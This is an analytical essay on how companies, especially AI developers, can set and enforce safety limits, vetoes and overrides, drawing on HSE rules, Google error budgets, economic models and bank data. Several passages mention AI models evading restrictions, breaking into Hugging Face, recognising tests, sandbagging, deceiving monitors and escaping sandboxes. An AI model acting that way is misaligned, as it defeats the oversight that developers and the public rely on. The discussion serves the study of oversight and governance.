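Here the factor of 10 is stricter than the limit. But if testing stopped helping while the chance was still 1 in 5,000, the limit would block the product permanently, while the disproportion test would let the company launch once it had run out of worthwhile safeguards. HSE's 2001 guidance on tolerable risk therefore adds an upper limit, treating a yearly chance of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable in all but exceptional cases.

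The test also puts the burden on the company to show that a safeguard costs far too much. HSE doesn't let a company omit a safeguard on the grounds that it can't afford it or that its project would no longer be viable. Commercial value still counts as part of the cost, but it is given much less weight.

The discount corrects for some of the bias that worries people who want safety staff to ignore revenue. If the true harm in the $300m example is ten times the estimate, a plain cost test wrongly rejects the safeguard, and a factor of 10 prevents that mistake. But an executive who wants to avoid paying for the safeguard still only has to persuade people that the expected harm is $29m instead of $40m.

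It is also unclear how large the factor should be. HSE says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and its own guidance doesn't define "gross" either. At the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the regulator suggested factors of up to 3 for workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and up to 10 for high ones. In *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949*, a discussion on a forum for safety professionals, one contributor objects that a factor of 10 could mean spending £20m to prevent one death when the same money might do much more good elsewhere. This objection is fair when a government is spending the money, but weaker when the company would otherwise keep it.

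The legal basis is also open to dispute. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a claim for compensation, not a criminal case, and came before the 1974 Act that now governs workplace safety.

### Error budgets in software

An error budget is the amount of failure that a company allows an online service in a given period. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes how Google's reliability engineers use one. In its example, a game service aims to answer 99.9% of requests correctly, so if it gets a million requests in four weeks, it may fail 1,000 of them. While any budget remains, developers can launch new features. Once the service has overspent it, they can launch only the most urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target.

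Google considers the value of a higher target before choosing one, because it costs more and slows down new features. Once the target is set, the reliability engineers don't have to argue about each launch. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* claims this removes the "structural tension" between them and the developers. Developers also have a reason to be careful, since a bad launch uses up the allowance for later ones. According to Thurgood, software changes cause about 70% of Google's outages, so stopping launches deals with the main cause.

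A limit set in advance can still work badly. If the budget resets each calendar month, a team that overspends on the first day can't launch for a month, while one that overspends on day 28 may not have to delay anything. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, recommend counting the last 30 days instead. They also warn that developers may keep writing new features during a freeze and release them all at once afterwards. Google has seen this after freezes for Black Friday and New Year, with unusually many failures the following week.

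Another problem is deciding which failures count. Under the example policy, a team may keep working on new features if a company-wide network fault or another team's service caused the outage. That seems fair, but it gives developers a reason to blame outages on someone else. The policy has the chief technology officer settle disputes.

Error budgets count failures that have already happened, so they work best when failures are frequent, small and easy to reverse. A product with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $50bn accident would probably have no recorded failures before the accident. Google's *Embracing Risk* notes that makers of safety-critical systems typically include their tolerance for risk in the product's definition.

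An AI company could instead set a budget for warning signs, such as attempts by a model to get around its restrictions. OpenAI adopted a related rule after its models broke into Hugging Face. If monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff don't have to estimate the harm or weigh it against the downsides of pausing, because the rule limits how long they may remain unsure, which is much easier to measure. However, any budget for warning signs gives people a reason to report fewer of them.

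### Overrides on the record

A company can also give the safety team a veto and let one named person overrule it. The team objects in writing, which stops the launch. The product team can appeal to, say, the chief executive, who either upholds the veto or, in a signed document, describes the objection, answers it and accepts the risk. The board gets a copy early enough to intervene before the launch, since afterwards it could only criticise.

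Google's reliability engineers have an informal version of a veto that can be overruled. Hilton and colleagues suggest giving product managers a "silver bullet", a very limited right to override a freeze when the company has to release a feature, perhaps for a conference. Using it should be burdensome, and the company should treat each use as a failure and investigate how to avoid another, so that overrides don't become the normal way to launch.

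An override can correct many mistakes, because even a fairly good safety team can be wrong in most of its vetoes. Suppose product teams propose 100 launches, ten of which the company should stop. The safety team vetoes seven of those ten, and also vetoes nine of the other 90 by mistake. If the chief executive can tell mistaken vetoes from correct ones reasonably well, and overrules six of the mistaken ones and one of the correct ones, six more good launches and one more bad one go ahead.

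That is worthwhile if the bad launch does less than six times as much damage as a mistaken veto, which is plausible for most software but not for a product that might start an epidemic. A company could reasonably allow overrides for ordinary harms and make the veto final for a short list of catastrophes.

The main danger is that overruling vetoes becomes routine, particularly if the person with that power is also responsible for revenue. A written record lets the board count how often it happens. If the chief executive has overruled 15 of the last 16 vetoes, either the safety team has poor judgement or the veto is a formality, and the directors ought to find out which. A signed override is also useful evidence for anyone who later sues the company. This should make executives more careful, but it may also lead them to settle disagreements before anyone writes anything down.

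### Changing the limit before a launch

All of these arrangements are weak if the people who want to launch can rewrite the rules. Suppose the company in the worked example has a limit of 1 in 10,000 and has reduced the chance of an accident to 1 in 5,000. It can spend $15m on another month of testing, or it can raise the limit to 1 in 5,000 and launch today. A year earlier, nobody would have had a particular reason to want the higher limit, but now it would save the company $15m, and everyone involved knows which product would benefit.

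AI companies mostly write their own limits and can change them. OpenAI says it will update its Frontier Governance Framework as its processes and legal requirements change. The head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel are among those who can propose changes, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Regular revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a change improves the limits or is an excuse to weaken them.

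A company can also write an exception into its rules, as OpenAI did by allowing itself to adjust its safeguards if a less careful rival releases high-risk AI. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) links the exception to growing commercial pressure. An exception with published conditions is better than one that executives invent at launch time, because others can check whether the conditions are met, although OpenAI itself decides whether they are.

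A company could adopt a notice period, under which it could tighten a limit immediately but would have to wait three months before a looser one took effect. In the worked example, waiting for the looser limit would cost $45m, while doing the testing needed to meet the existing one would cost $15m, so the company would do the testing. The notice has to be longer than the time it would take to comply. When nobody knows how to comply, a notice period only sets a date for abandoning the limit. That may be common in AI, where some safeguards, such as protection from the most capable state hackers, don't exist yet.

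California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change to their safety framework, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. A company could therefore loosen a limit and launch a product before disclosing or justifying the change.

Loosening a limit could require approval from someone outside the company who gains nothing from the launch. This still works when the company can't meet the limit, because the outsider can refuse to loosen it. Bank supervisors do something similar when they approve the models that large banks use to calculate their capital requirements. But an outsider will usually know less than the company, and may keep a badly chosen limit in place because approving a change looks risky.

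It also matters who the outsider is. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. A body that companies run together could stop one of them from quietly lowering its standards, but it would be less reliable if they all wanted lower standards.

A fine deters a company from breaking a limit only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is larger than the gain. If breaking the limit is worth $15m and regulators catch one violation in three, the fine has to be more than $45m. California's maximum is $1m per violation. A company that changes its framework before launching may also not have violated it.

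British employers can't rewrite their duty to reduce risk, because an Act of Parliament sets it. That seems better than a larger fine for breaking a promise that the company can edit. For AI companies, a sensible combination would be a notice period before changing ordinary limits and outside approval for changing the few that guard against catastrophe.

### Whether anyone can measure the risk

A limit of 1 in 10,000 is useful only if somebody can tell whether a product meets it. Testing alone can't establish this for an AI model. Suppose a model will have a billion conversations, each with the same small, independent chance of causing a catastrophe. For the total chance to stay below 1 in 10,000, the chance in each conversation has to be below about 1 in 10 trillion. Testers would need roughly 30 trillion conversations without a catastrophe to be 95% confident of that.

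The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer similarly argues in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* that a model may have problems too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur once many people are using it. Real models are even harder to test than this calculation implies, because some can recognise a test and behave differently.

Other industries deal with this through safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The developer explains what could go wrong, which safeguards would prevent it and what evidence there is that they work. A reviewer can then challenge any step, even if nobody can test the conclusion directly.

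Under OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, the safety documents for a training run should cover how the team is discouraging bad behaviour, containing the model and monitoring it. Someone from another team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, adds that the Safety and Security Committee should have access to the documents and that a training run should pause automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time.

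The guidelines include some measurable limits. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track how often a model realises it is being tested and set thresholds that would block the run. But this measures how far developers can trust their tests, not how likely a catastrophe is. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not use by employees or release to the public, so passing them isn't enough to justify a launch. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

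A developer could still try to calculate the total risk from the reliability of each safeguard. OpenAI organises its protections into four layers so that the others can help if one fails. If each layer failed once in 100 attempts, and the failures were independent, all four would fail together once in 100 million attempts. But a model clever enough to deceive its monitors might also find a way out of its sandbox, the sealed environment that contains it. If whatever defeats one layer defeats them all, the chance of all four failing together is 1 in 100. Both figures use the same test results, and they differ only because they rely on different guesses about how the failures are related.

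Some risks are never measured against a threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies its thresholds only to risks that meet several criteria, including being measurable. It puts sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, in a separate research category, along with undermining safeguards. Both behaviours would make the other measurements unreliable.

OpenAI has proposed limits on how capable a model is, measured by perplexity, rather than on how much harm it might do, partly because companies can measure general capability more easily. According to InfoCom, outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI wants the safety requirements at the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the model, because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

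For now, whether an AI system met a numerical limit on the chance of catastrophe would mostly be a matter of opinion. Numbers are more useful for narrower questions, such as how quickly staff answer an alarm or how often a safeguard fails in testing. Someone still has to judge whether the whole safety argument is convincing, and people whose job is to build that argument may talk themselves into believing it. OpenAI's dissent reports are a good precaution against this, provided their writers don't suffer for dissenting.

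Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, partly because a list of known dangers can leave out the one that matters. He would also count an AI's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. He wanted more people to hold vetoes under OpenAI's original procedure, and he still does, this time including technical staff.

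## How a veto changes the behaviour of both sides

Each extra person with a veto stops some dangerous launches and some good ones, and usually stops fewer dangerous launches for every good one than the person before. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1980s, and how people change their behaviour when someone else can overrule them. Their models leave out most of what happens in a real company, but they help to show what has to be true for a veto to work.

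### What a second reviewer adds

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising reviewers who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, while in a "polyarchy" one approval is enough. A safety team with a veto over a product executive's decisions forms a hierarchy with the executive, because a launch needs approval from both.

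Suppose product teams propose 100 launches, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. Each reviewer approves a good launch with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3, whatever the other reviewers decide.

| Who has to approve | Good launches that go ahead | Bad launches that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 72 | 3 |
| Both of two reviewers | 57.6 | 0.9 |
| All of three reviewers | 46.1 | 0.3 |
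| Either of two reviewers | 86.4 | 5.1 |

The second reviewer in a hierarchy blocks 2.1 of the three bad launches that got past the first, but also 14.4 of the 72 good ones. This second review is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad launch is more than about 6.9 times the benefit of a good one (14.4 ÷ 2.1). The threshold is about 2.6 for the first reviewer, compared with launching everything, and about 18 for a third. It rises because each review increases the share of good launches among those that remain. Of the launches that reach the second reviewer, 96% are good, so most of those the reviewer blocks are good too.

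If a bad launch does less than 6.9 times as much harm as a good one does good, the company should give the second reviewer the power to approve launches that the first has rejected, instead of a veto. This adds 14.4 good launches and 2.1 bad ones, the same numbers that a second veto would remove. So a company whose failures are mostly harmless may need a better appeals process more than it needs another veto. But if a bad launch could start an epidemic, the potential harm easily exceeds even the threshold for adding a third reviewer.

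Reviews also take time and money. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) included both in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* when they worked out how many reviewers an organisation should have. If a good launch is worth $10m and a bad one loses $100m, the second reviewer saves $210m by blocking bad launches and gives up $144m by blocking good ones. The net gain is $66m from reviewing 75 launches, so each review is worthwhile only if it costs less than $880,000, including the cost of any delay.

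These figures assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Suppose a busy second reviewer copies the first one's verdict half the time. That reviewer then blocks half as many launches of each kind. The threshold is still 6.9, but the company gains only half as much.

Shared blind spots do more damage. Suppose seven of the ten bad launches have obvious faults that every reviewer catches, and the other three have faults that no reviewer can detect. Each reviewer still approves 30% of bad launches, but the second reviewer catches none of the three that get past the first. If the second reviewer still blocks 14.4 good launches by mistake, adding them leaves the company worse off, however much harm a bad launch does. In a milder case, five of the bad launches each have a 10% chance of getting past any reviewer, and the other five each have a 50% chance. The second reviewer then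 catches 1.7 bad launches instead of 2.1, and the threshold rises to about 8.5.

A company should therefore consider whether a second reviewer has different evidence as well as good judgement. A safety team that runs its own tests is likely to catch things the product team missed, but one that rereads the product team's results may mostly add mistaken vetoes.

### Two people with opposite goals

The screening model treats a reviewer's accuracy as fixed, but reviewers find more problems when they look harder, and how hard they look depends partly on what they stand to gain. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that a company may learn more by having one person investigate a product's benefits and another its dangers than by asking one careful employee to investigate both. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain Dewatripont and Tirole's model clearly and extend it in *Sequential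 Advocacy*.

Suppose a company is running a limited trial of a product. It will release the product widely if it finds only evidence of large benefits, and withdraw it if it finds only evidence of danger. If it finds both or neither, it will continue the trial. The company can't verify how hard anyone searched, or write a contract that depends on what they found, so it can only base rewards on its final decision. This makes it hard to motivate one person to search for both kinds of evidence, because finding both leads to the same decision, and so the same reward, as finding neither.

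Suppose each search takes $21,000 worth of effort and has a 30% chance of finding something. With two advocates, each gets what they want only if their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 21% of the time. A reward of $100,000 is then just enough to make searching worthwhile, and the company pays out $42,000 on average.

A single employee gets the reward if exactly one of the two searches succeeds. Doing one search gives them a 30% chance of this, and doing both gives 42%. The second search adds only 12 percentage points, so the reward has to be $175,000 to make it worth doing, and the average payout is $73,500. Even this assumes the employee plans both searches in advance. If they can do one at a time, they will stop as soon as they find something, because further evidence could only lose them the reward. And if each search has at least a 50% chance of success, no reward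 of this kind will persuade them to do both.

The model also depends on a third person who hears both sides and decides. If the safety team has a final veto and may consider only harm, evidence of the product's benefits can't change the decision, so the product team has less reason to collect any. The company may learn a lot about the dangers of its products without finding out what it gives up by blocking them.

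The model assumes that nobody can forge or hide evidence, which is optimistic. It also leaves out professional pride. Many safety researchers would look for danger even if their pay didn't depend on what they found, but they would probably look less hard if they also had to argue for the launch.

Beniers and colleagues add that advocates may do better to work one after the other. In most European governments, the spending ministries first make the case for larger budgets, and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut them. If both sides search at the same time, one side's early success can discourage the other. For example, once the product team has found strong evidence of benefits, the safety team can still keep the product in the trial but can no longer get it withdrawn. To keep the safety team searching, the company has to reward it when the product stays in the trial too, which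 sometimes means paying it for finding nothing. If the product team goes first, the company can set the safety team's reward after seeing the case for release. But the decision then takes longer or, if there is a deadline, each side has less time to search.

Advocates also need similar resources. In *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey modelled two opponents who pay for public evidence to influence a decision maker. When evidence becomes more expensive for one opponent, that one collects less and the other collects more. People in their laboratory experiment behaved much as the model predicted. If companies work the same way, cutting a safety team's testing budget makes the case for launching look stronger, both because the safety team collects less evidence and because the product team collects more in favour of launching.

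Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give a different reason for separating the two jobs. In their model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, some easier to measure than others, and a reward for one task draws attention away from the rest. In their example, teachers who receive bonuses for their students' test scores spend less time encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Paying these teachers a fixed salary can be better, even though the tests accurately measure the skills they cover.

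A company can easily measure launch dates and revenue, but not accidents that didn't happen. A product manager who gets a large bonus for launching on time is therefore likely to neglect safety, even if they are honest and no greedier than most people. The company can shrink the bonus or give the safety work to someone else.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer who splits work between two people should make their jobs as different as possible, even if both people are equally good at everything. One person should do everything that is easy to measure and receive strong incentives, while the other does everything that is hard to measure and receives weak ones. This suggests paying product managers partly by results and safety staff mostly by salary. Shares that become more valuable with each successful launch seem a particularly bad way to pay a safety team.

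They admit that a company can't always separate its tasks so neatly. A factory worker who rushes can't hand the job of being careful to a colleague, and much of a product's safety depends on small decisions by the engineers who build it. A company that gives its engineers large launch bonuses and relies on a safety team to catch the resulting problems is probably expecting too much of that team.

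One of their results seems to count against vetoes. In the model, two people should never be responsible for the same task, because both would then bear the risk of it going wrong through bad luck, and the company would have to compensate them both. But this result assumes that one person's work on a task is a perfect substitute for the other's, and someone who checks a design for mistakes does something its designer can't easily do.

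### When the product team knows more

A safety team can have the right to stop a launch but know too little to control the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". In their model, a subordinate looks for a good project and recommends one to a superior, who may also investigate. A superior who learns enough picks the project they like best, but one who learns nothing accepts the recommendation because choosing blindly could be worse.

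Suppose a chief executive fully understands 20% of the decisions that reach them, and a product team understands 90% of its own. The product team then has real authority over 72% of the decisions (0.8 × 0.9), although the chief executive has formal authority over all of them. The team's share rises when the chief executive has too much to do or too little time. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they weren't involved before receiving it.

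A safety team is in a slightly better position than the superior in the basic model. There, the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the superior worse off than doing nothing, so accepting it blindly is reasonable. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that if some projects would do harm, the superior can refuse to approve any project until the subordinate proves it isn't harmful. A reviewer who knows very little can use this to get information from a product team that knows a lot.

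The best theoretical argument for an approval right is that the launch waits until the product team produces evidence that the model is safe. But this works only if the reviewer can check the evidence. If the team can offer only its opinion, the reviewer has to trust the team or block every launch. Testing cannot rule out rare catastrophes from AI, so reviewers may often face that choice when assessing those risks.

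Oversight can also discourage the product team from looking for good projects, since it gets less out of finding one if somebody else may choose a different one. Suppose the team's favourite project is worth 60% as much to the company as the best one available. The chief executive intervenes in a share *E* of decisions and picks the best project each time. The team would be certain to find its favourite if left alone, but its chance of doing so falls to 1 − *E* as the chief executive intervenes more. As a share of the maximum, the company then gets

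*E* + 0.6(1 − *E*)².

With no intervention, this is 60%. It falls to about 58% if the chief executive intervenes in a sixth of decisions, and the company gains only if the chief executive intervenes in more than a third. Occasional intervention can therefore be worse than none, even before counting the chief executive's time.

A safety veto should discourage a product team less than this, because the team keeps its favourite project whenever it's safe. But the safety team can't replace a rejected project with a better one, so the company gets nothing from that project until somebody fixes it.

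### Blame for the two kinds of error

A veto holder with all the necessary information may still make bad decisions. If a bad launch does nine times as much harm as a good launch does good, the company should launch whenever the chance that a product is bad is below 10%. But if the veto holder expects a wrongful release to damage their career 99 times as much as a wrongful block would, they will approve a product only when that chance is below 1%. They will block every product whose risk is between 1% and 10%, although launching those products would, on balance, benefit the company and the public.

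The usual evidence for this comes from drug approval. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said he couldn't find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, but committees had criticised its approvals too many times to count. Patients who die waiting for a drug seldom know it could have saved them, whereas the victims of a dangerous drug and their lawyers know which agency approved it.

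The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after 1962, when Congress began to require proof that drugs worked. He concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. But the number of new drugs also fell in other countries over the same period, so the law probably didn't cause the whole decline.

More recent work finds the FDA too cautious about some diseases and too lax about others. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates which standard of proof would do the least harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. The conventional standard allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass its trial. By the paper's estimates, the agency should accept a chance of about 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, but only 1.2% to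 1.5% for prostate cancer.

These answers depend on how they weighed side effects against untreated disease, and other people would weigh them differently. Still, a regulator that only feared blame should be too strict about every disease. Being too strict about one cancer and too lax about another looks more like the result of applying one standard to very different diseases, which is a general weakness of fixed limits.

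Blame for wrongful blocks also depends on who notices them. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency soon sped up its process for such drugs. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found in 2002 that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease they treated had a wealthy patient organisation or more press coverage, so the agency seems to have responded to people who could complain.

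Inside a company, usually only the product team can complain, and it can do so to the chief executive every day until someone changes the decision. Until there is an accident, a safety officer may therefore be blamed more for wrongly blocking launches than for wrongly allowing them, which is the opposite of the FDA's problem. The drug evidence is a better guide to how an officer with a secure job and a final veto would behave.

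A company can correct some of this by finding out how often its vetoes are mistaken. When the possible harm is small, it could pick a few blocked products at random, release them to a small group of users and count how many cause trouble. It can't do this with a product that might cause a catastrophe.

### How product teams respond

The best thing a veto can do is stop a team from proposing dangerous products in the first place. Suppose a product team would get $100,000 in bonuses and career benefits from an excellent product, but would have to put in $40,000 worth of effort to find one. It could get $70,000 from a risky product that it can ship immediately. The excellent product is worth only $60,000 to the team after the effort, so the team ships the risky one. If the safety team would certainly veto the risky product, the product team has to choose between $60,000 and nothing, so it puts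 in the effort to find the excellent product.

Here the veto increases initiative instead of reducing it. Aghion and Tirole discuss a case like this after a referee pointed out that freedom can make a subordinate lazy. They propose forbidding the harmful project in advance or, if nobody can recognise it until later, giving the superior a veto over only such projects.

They also explain that more oversight improves behaviour when both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, as with tax evasion or embezzlement, but discourages effort when the subordinate has to discover what is worth doing. A safety veto is therefore likely to work best against familiar dangers, where a product team knows what the reviewers will reject and can design the product to avoid it. It may work less well when a model has abilities nobody has seen before, because the team can't tell what the reviewers will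 approve.

Product teams can also respond by telling the safety team less. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate decides whether to share information that would help the superior investigate. A subordinate with a 90% chance of identifying their favourite project will share the information only if the superior's choice would give them more than 90% of the benefit they would get from that project. A subordinate who has the right to decide always gains from a better-informed superior, because they can use the superior's suggestions when they have no idea of their own and ignore them otherwise.

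If this is right, safety staff who gain a veto may hear less from product teams than they did as advisers. The effect should be strongest where the two sides disagree most, which is also where the company most needs the veto. When they want nearly the same thing, having to answer to the safety team can encourage the product team to share more. A company that introduces a veto should probably also give safety staff direct access to test results and the engineers who produced them, so that they depend less on what the product team chooses to report.

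The third response is to take less care. Suppose a product team designs 50 products with dangerous faults and catches 80% of them itself, leaving ten. A safety team that catches 70% of the rest would reduce the ten to three. But if the product team relaxes because someone else is checking, and catches only half of the 50, then 25 reach the safety team and 7.5 get through, so the veto still helps, but much less than the company expected. If the product team catches fewer than a third, more dangerous products reach the public than before the veto.

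Nobody has measured that figure for AI companies, but one experiment suggests that checking on people can make them try less hard. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Kosfeld and Falk (2006) gave one person in each pair 120 money units and asked how many they would give to the other, who would receive twice that amount. The receiver could first require a minimum gift of five, ten or 20 units, depending on the version, or leave the giver free to choose. A purely selfish giver would give only the minimum, so the receiver should get more by requiring one.

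With a minimum of five or ten, however, most givers gave less when the receiver imposed it than when the receiver trusted them, and the receiver lost on average by imposing it. With a minimum of 20, the loss from generous givers roughly cancelled the gain from selfish ones. Most of the givers who reacted badly saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

But the result may not be very reliable. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the two versions with the lower minimums three times, using 364 students in Germany and Italy. Some givers again gave less when the receiver imposed a minimum, but the effect was mostly small and rarely outweighed the benefit of making selfish people give something. The researchers suspect that the original result depended a lot on who took part.

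They also found a gap between what people said and what they did. In a questionnaire about imaginary jobs, the same students said that being controlled would make them much less motivated, just as people had in the original study. When another 228 students played the game for a flat fee, so that their choices cost them nothing, the hidden costs again outweighed the benefits. If a company asks its engineers whether a safety veto would demotivate them, their answers may therefore overstate the effect on their work.

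All of these experiments involved strangers who interacted anonymously and only once. Ploner and colleagues mention evidence that people expect more autonomy in close working relationships, so coworkers might resent a veto more than strangers resent a minimum gift. The experiments also measured generosity rather than care in looking for faults. Banks, where risk officers review thousands of similar loans, are a better place to look for changes in care.

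How a company imposes control also seems to matter. When Kosfeld and Falk set the minimum themselves instead of letting the receiver choose it, the bad reaction disappeared. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* describes a game with an investor as a third player. Control had hidden costs there too, but they were smaller when it took the form of impersonal rules. An engineer may accept a review that every product has to pass and still resent a safety officer who singles out their product.

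### Who gets a job with a veto

A veto gives executives who care mainly about revenue a reason to choose someone agreeable for the safety job. A person who is always finding problems would at worst annoy them as an adviser, but with a veto could stop the company's most important launch.

Suppose a company plans ten bad launches. A perceptive adviser without a veto would notice nine and persuade the chief executive to stop 60% of those, an average of 5.4 launches. If the job came with a veto, the chief executive would instead appoint someone who notices only four and blocks all of them. The company would be safer with the adviser. But if the chief executive listened to the adviser only 40% of the time, the adviser would stop an average of 3.6, and the veto would be slightly better.

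If a company's leaders choose who holds the veto, it may add least in the companies that need it most. Leaders who would ignore a perceptive adviser are likely to choose a veto holder who won't trouble them, while the leaders most likely to choose someone perceptive would have listened to that person's advice anyway.

In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. A capable leader can improve appointments throughout a centralised organisation, and presumably a poor one can do equally widespread damage. If the chief executive chooses the safety chief, who chooses the reviewers, one bad appointment could weaken every review for years.

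A board could choose the veto holder instead, give them a fixed term and prevent the chief executive from dismissing them. After the Columbia accident, NASA tried in a similar way to make its safety decisions independent of its programme managers. But directors may know less about the candidates than the chief executive does, and may ask the chief executive whom to choose.

Candidates for safety chief also select themselves. Anyone who expects to use a veto against the chief executive's wishes has to be prepared for years of conflict, and perhaps for losing the job. If those candidates withdraw, the ones who remain will be people content to take the title and salary without expecting to use the veto. Leaders can then end up with a compliant safety chief without looking for one.

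A safety officer who has never vetoed a launch may be too timid to do it, or may be so credible that product teams fix every serious problem before the review. It is hard to tell which from outside, but reading the minutes would help more than counting vetoes. If the officer is credible, the minutes should record launches that teams delayed or redesigned after the officer asked difficult questions.

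## What bank data show about risk teams with approval rights

Banks can measure whether an approval right works because they require risk staff to approve only some loans, and they learn within a few years which borrowers stopped paying. In *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, Berg (2015) found that requiring risk managers' approval for riskier mortgages cut defaults by more than half. Studies of chief risk officers and board risk committees, whose power over individual decisions is much less clear, have had mixed results.

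### Mortgages that needed a risk manager's approval

Tobias Berg, an economist, studied 76,372 mortgage applications at a large European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. A loan officer entered each applicant's details into a computer, which calculated a credit rating from 1 (best) to 12 (worst) and a loan-to-value ratio, the loan as a percentage of the property's value. The loan officer could approve most applications alone. The riskier 11% went to a risk manager, who made the final decision, usually within a day or two.

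The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to borrowers. They saw the same documents as the loan officers, but the bank paid them differently, as Berg (2014) explains in an earlier version of the paper. Loan officers earned more if they lent more, while risk managers received a fixed salary and took the blame if too many loans defaulted. In one case, the applicants wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed refurbishment, but they hadn't budgeted for the work and couldn't afford it. The loan officer had a reason to overlook this, but the risk manager rejected the loan.

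The bank sent its riskiest applications to risk managers. Within two years, 3.18% of the loans they approved defaulted, compared with 2.81% of those that loan officers approved alone. To make a fairer comparison, Berg used two methods that both depend on a change in the bank's rules.

Until May 2009, only loans for more than 100% of a property's value needed a risk manager's approval. The bank then extended the requirement to applicants with ratings of 6 to 8 who wanted to borrow 90% to 100% of the value, and to those with a rating of 8 who wanted 72% to 90%. The table shows how many loans for 90% to 100% of the value defaulted within two years, according to Berg's 2014 slides.

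| Credit rating | Loans from before May 2009 | Loans from May 2009 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (never needed approval) | 9.36% | 4.36% |
| 6 (needed approval from May 2009) | 14.15% | 2.54% |

A difference-in-differences estimate compares the change in loans affected by the new rule with the change in other loans, so anything that helped all borrowers equally, such as an improving economy, cancels out. If defaults on loans rated 6 had fallen in the same proportion as defaults on loans rated 5, about 6.6% of them would have defaulted, but only 2.5% did. Using all the loans, Berg estimated an odds ratio of about 0.41, meaning that the odds of default (the chance that a loan defaults divided by the chance that it doesn't) fell to about 41% of what they would otherwise have been. Defaults had been roughly flat in both groups before May 2009 and then fell abruptly in the affected group, which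 makes it less likely that a gradual change in the economy explains the result.

Berg's other method, a regression discontinuity, compares loans on either side of the cutoff between ratings 5 and 6 after the rule changed. Loans rated 6 should default more often than loans rated 5, and before May 2009 they did. Once they needed the risk team's approval, they defaulted less often than loans rated 5. After adjusting for the usual rise in defaults as ratings worsen, Berg estimated an odds ratio of about 0.34, which would lower the 4.36% default rate for loans rated 5 by 2.8 percentage points.

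Both estimates include the effect of any carelessness that the reviews caused. If loan officers checked these applicants less thoroughly because a risk manager would check them too, the risk managers more than made up for it.

Berg also considered whether the risk managers helped only because they were more experienced. If so, they should have helped most with applications from inexperienced loan officers, but they helped about equally with everyone's. They were also no more useful when the applicant was an existing customer, whom a loan officer might have wanted to please. Berg concludes that the improvement came from the two jobs' opposing incentives, much as the theory of opposed advocates predicts. That is plausible, though any competent second reader would probably have caught some of the bad loans, whatever their incentives.

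### Why the risk managers accepted 80% of applications

The risk managers accepted about 80% of the applications that needed their approval. Berg reports that they had an implicit commitment to accept a certain share. Without it, someone with a fixed salary who gets blamed for defaults would be safest rejecting nearly everything. The commitment protected the bank's business, so the risk managers could focus on risk when they reviewed an application.

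Rejecting one in five loan applications can halve the default rate if the risk managers choose well. Suppose five out of 100 loans would default. If the risk managers reject 20 applications, including three of those five, two of the remaining 80 loans default, which is 2.5%. In this example, 15% of the rejected loans would have defaulted, which is the figure in Berg's working paper. In a footnote, Berg assumes that the risk managers rejected a third of applications, and the formula there gives 10% instead of 15%.

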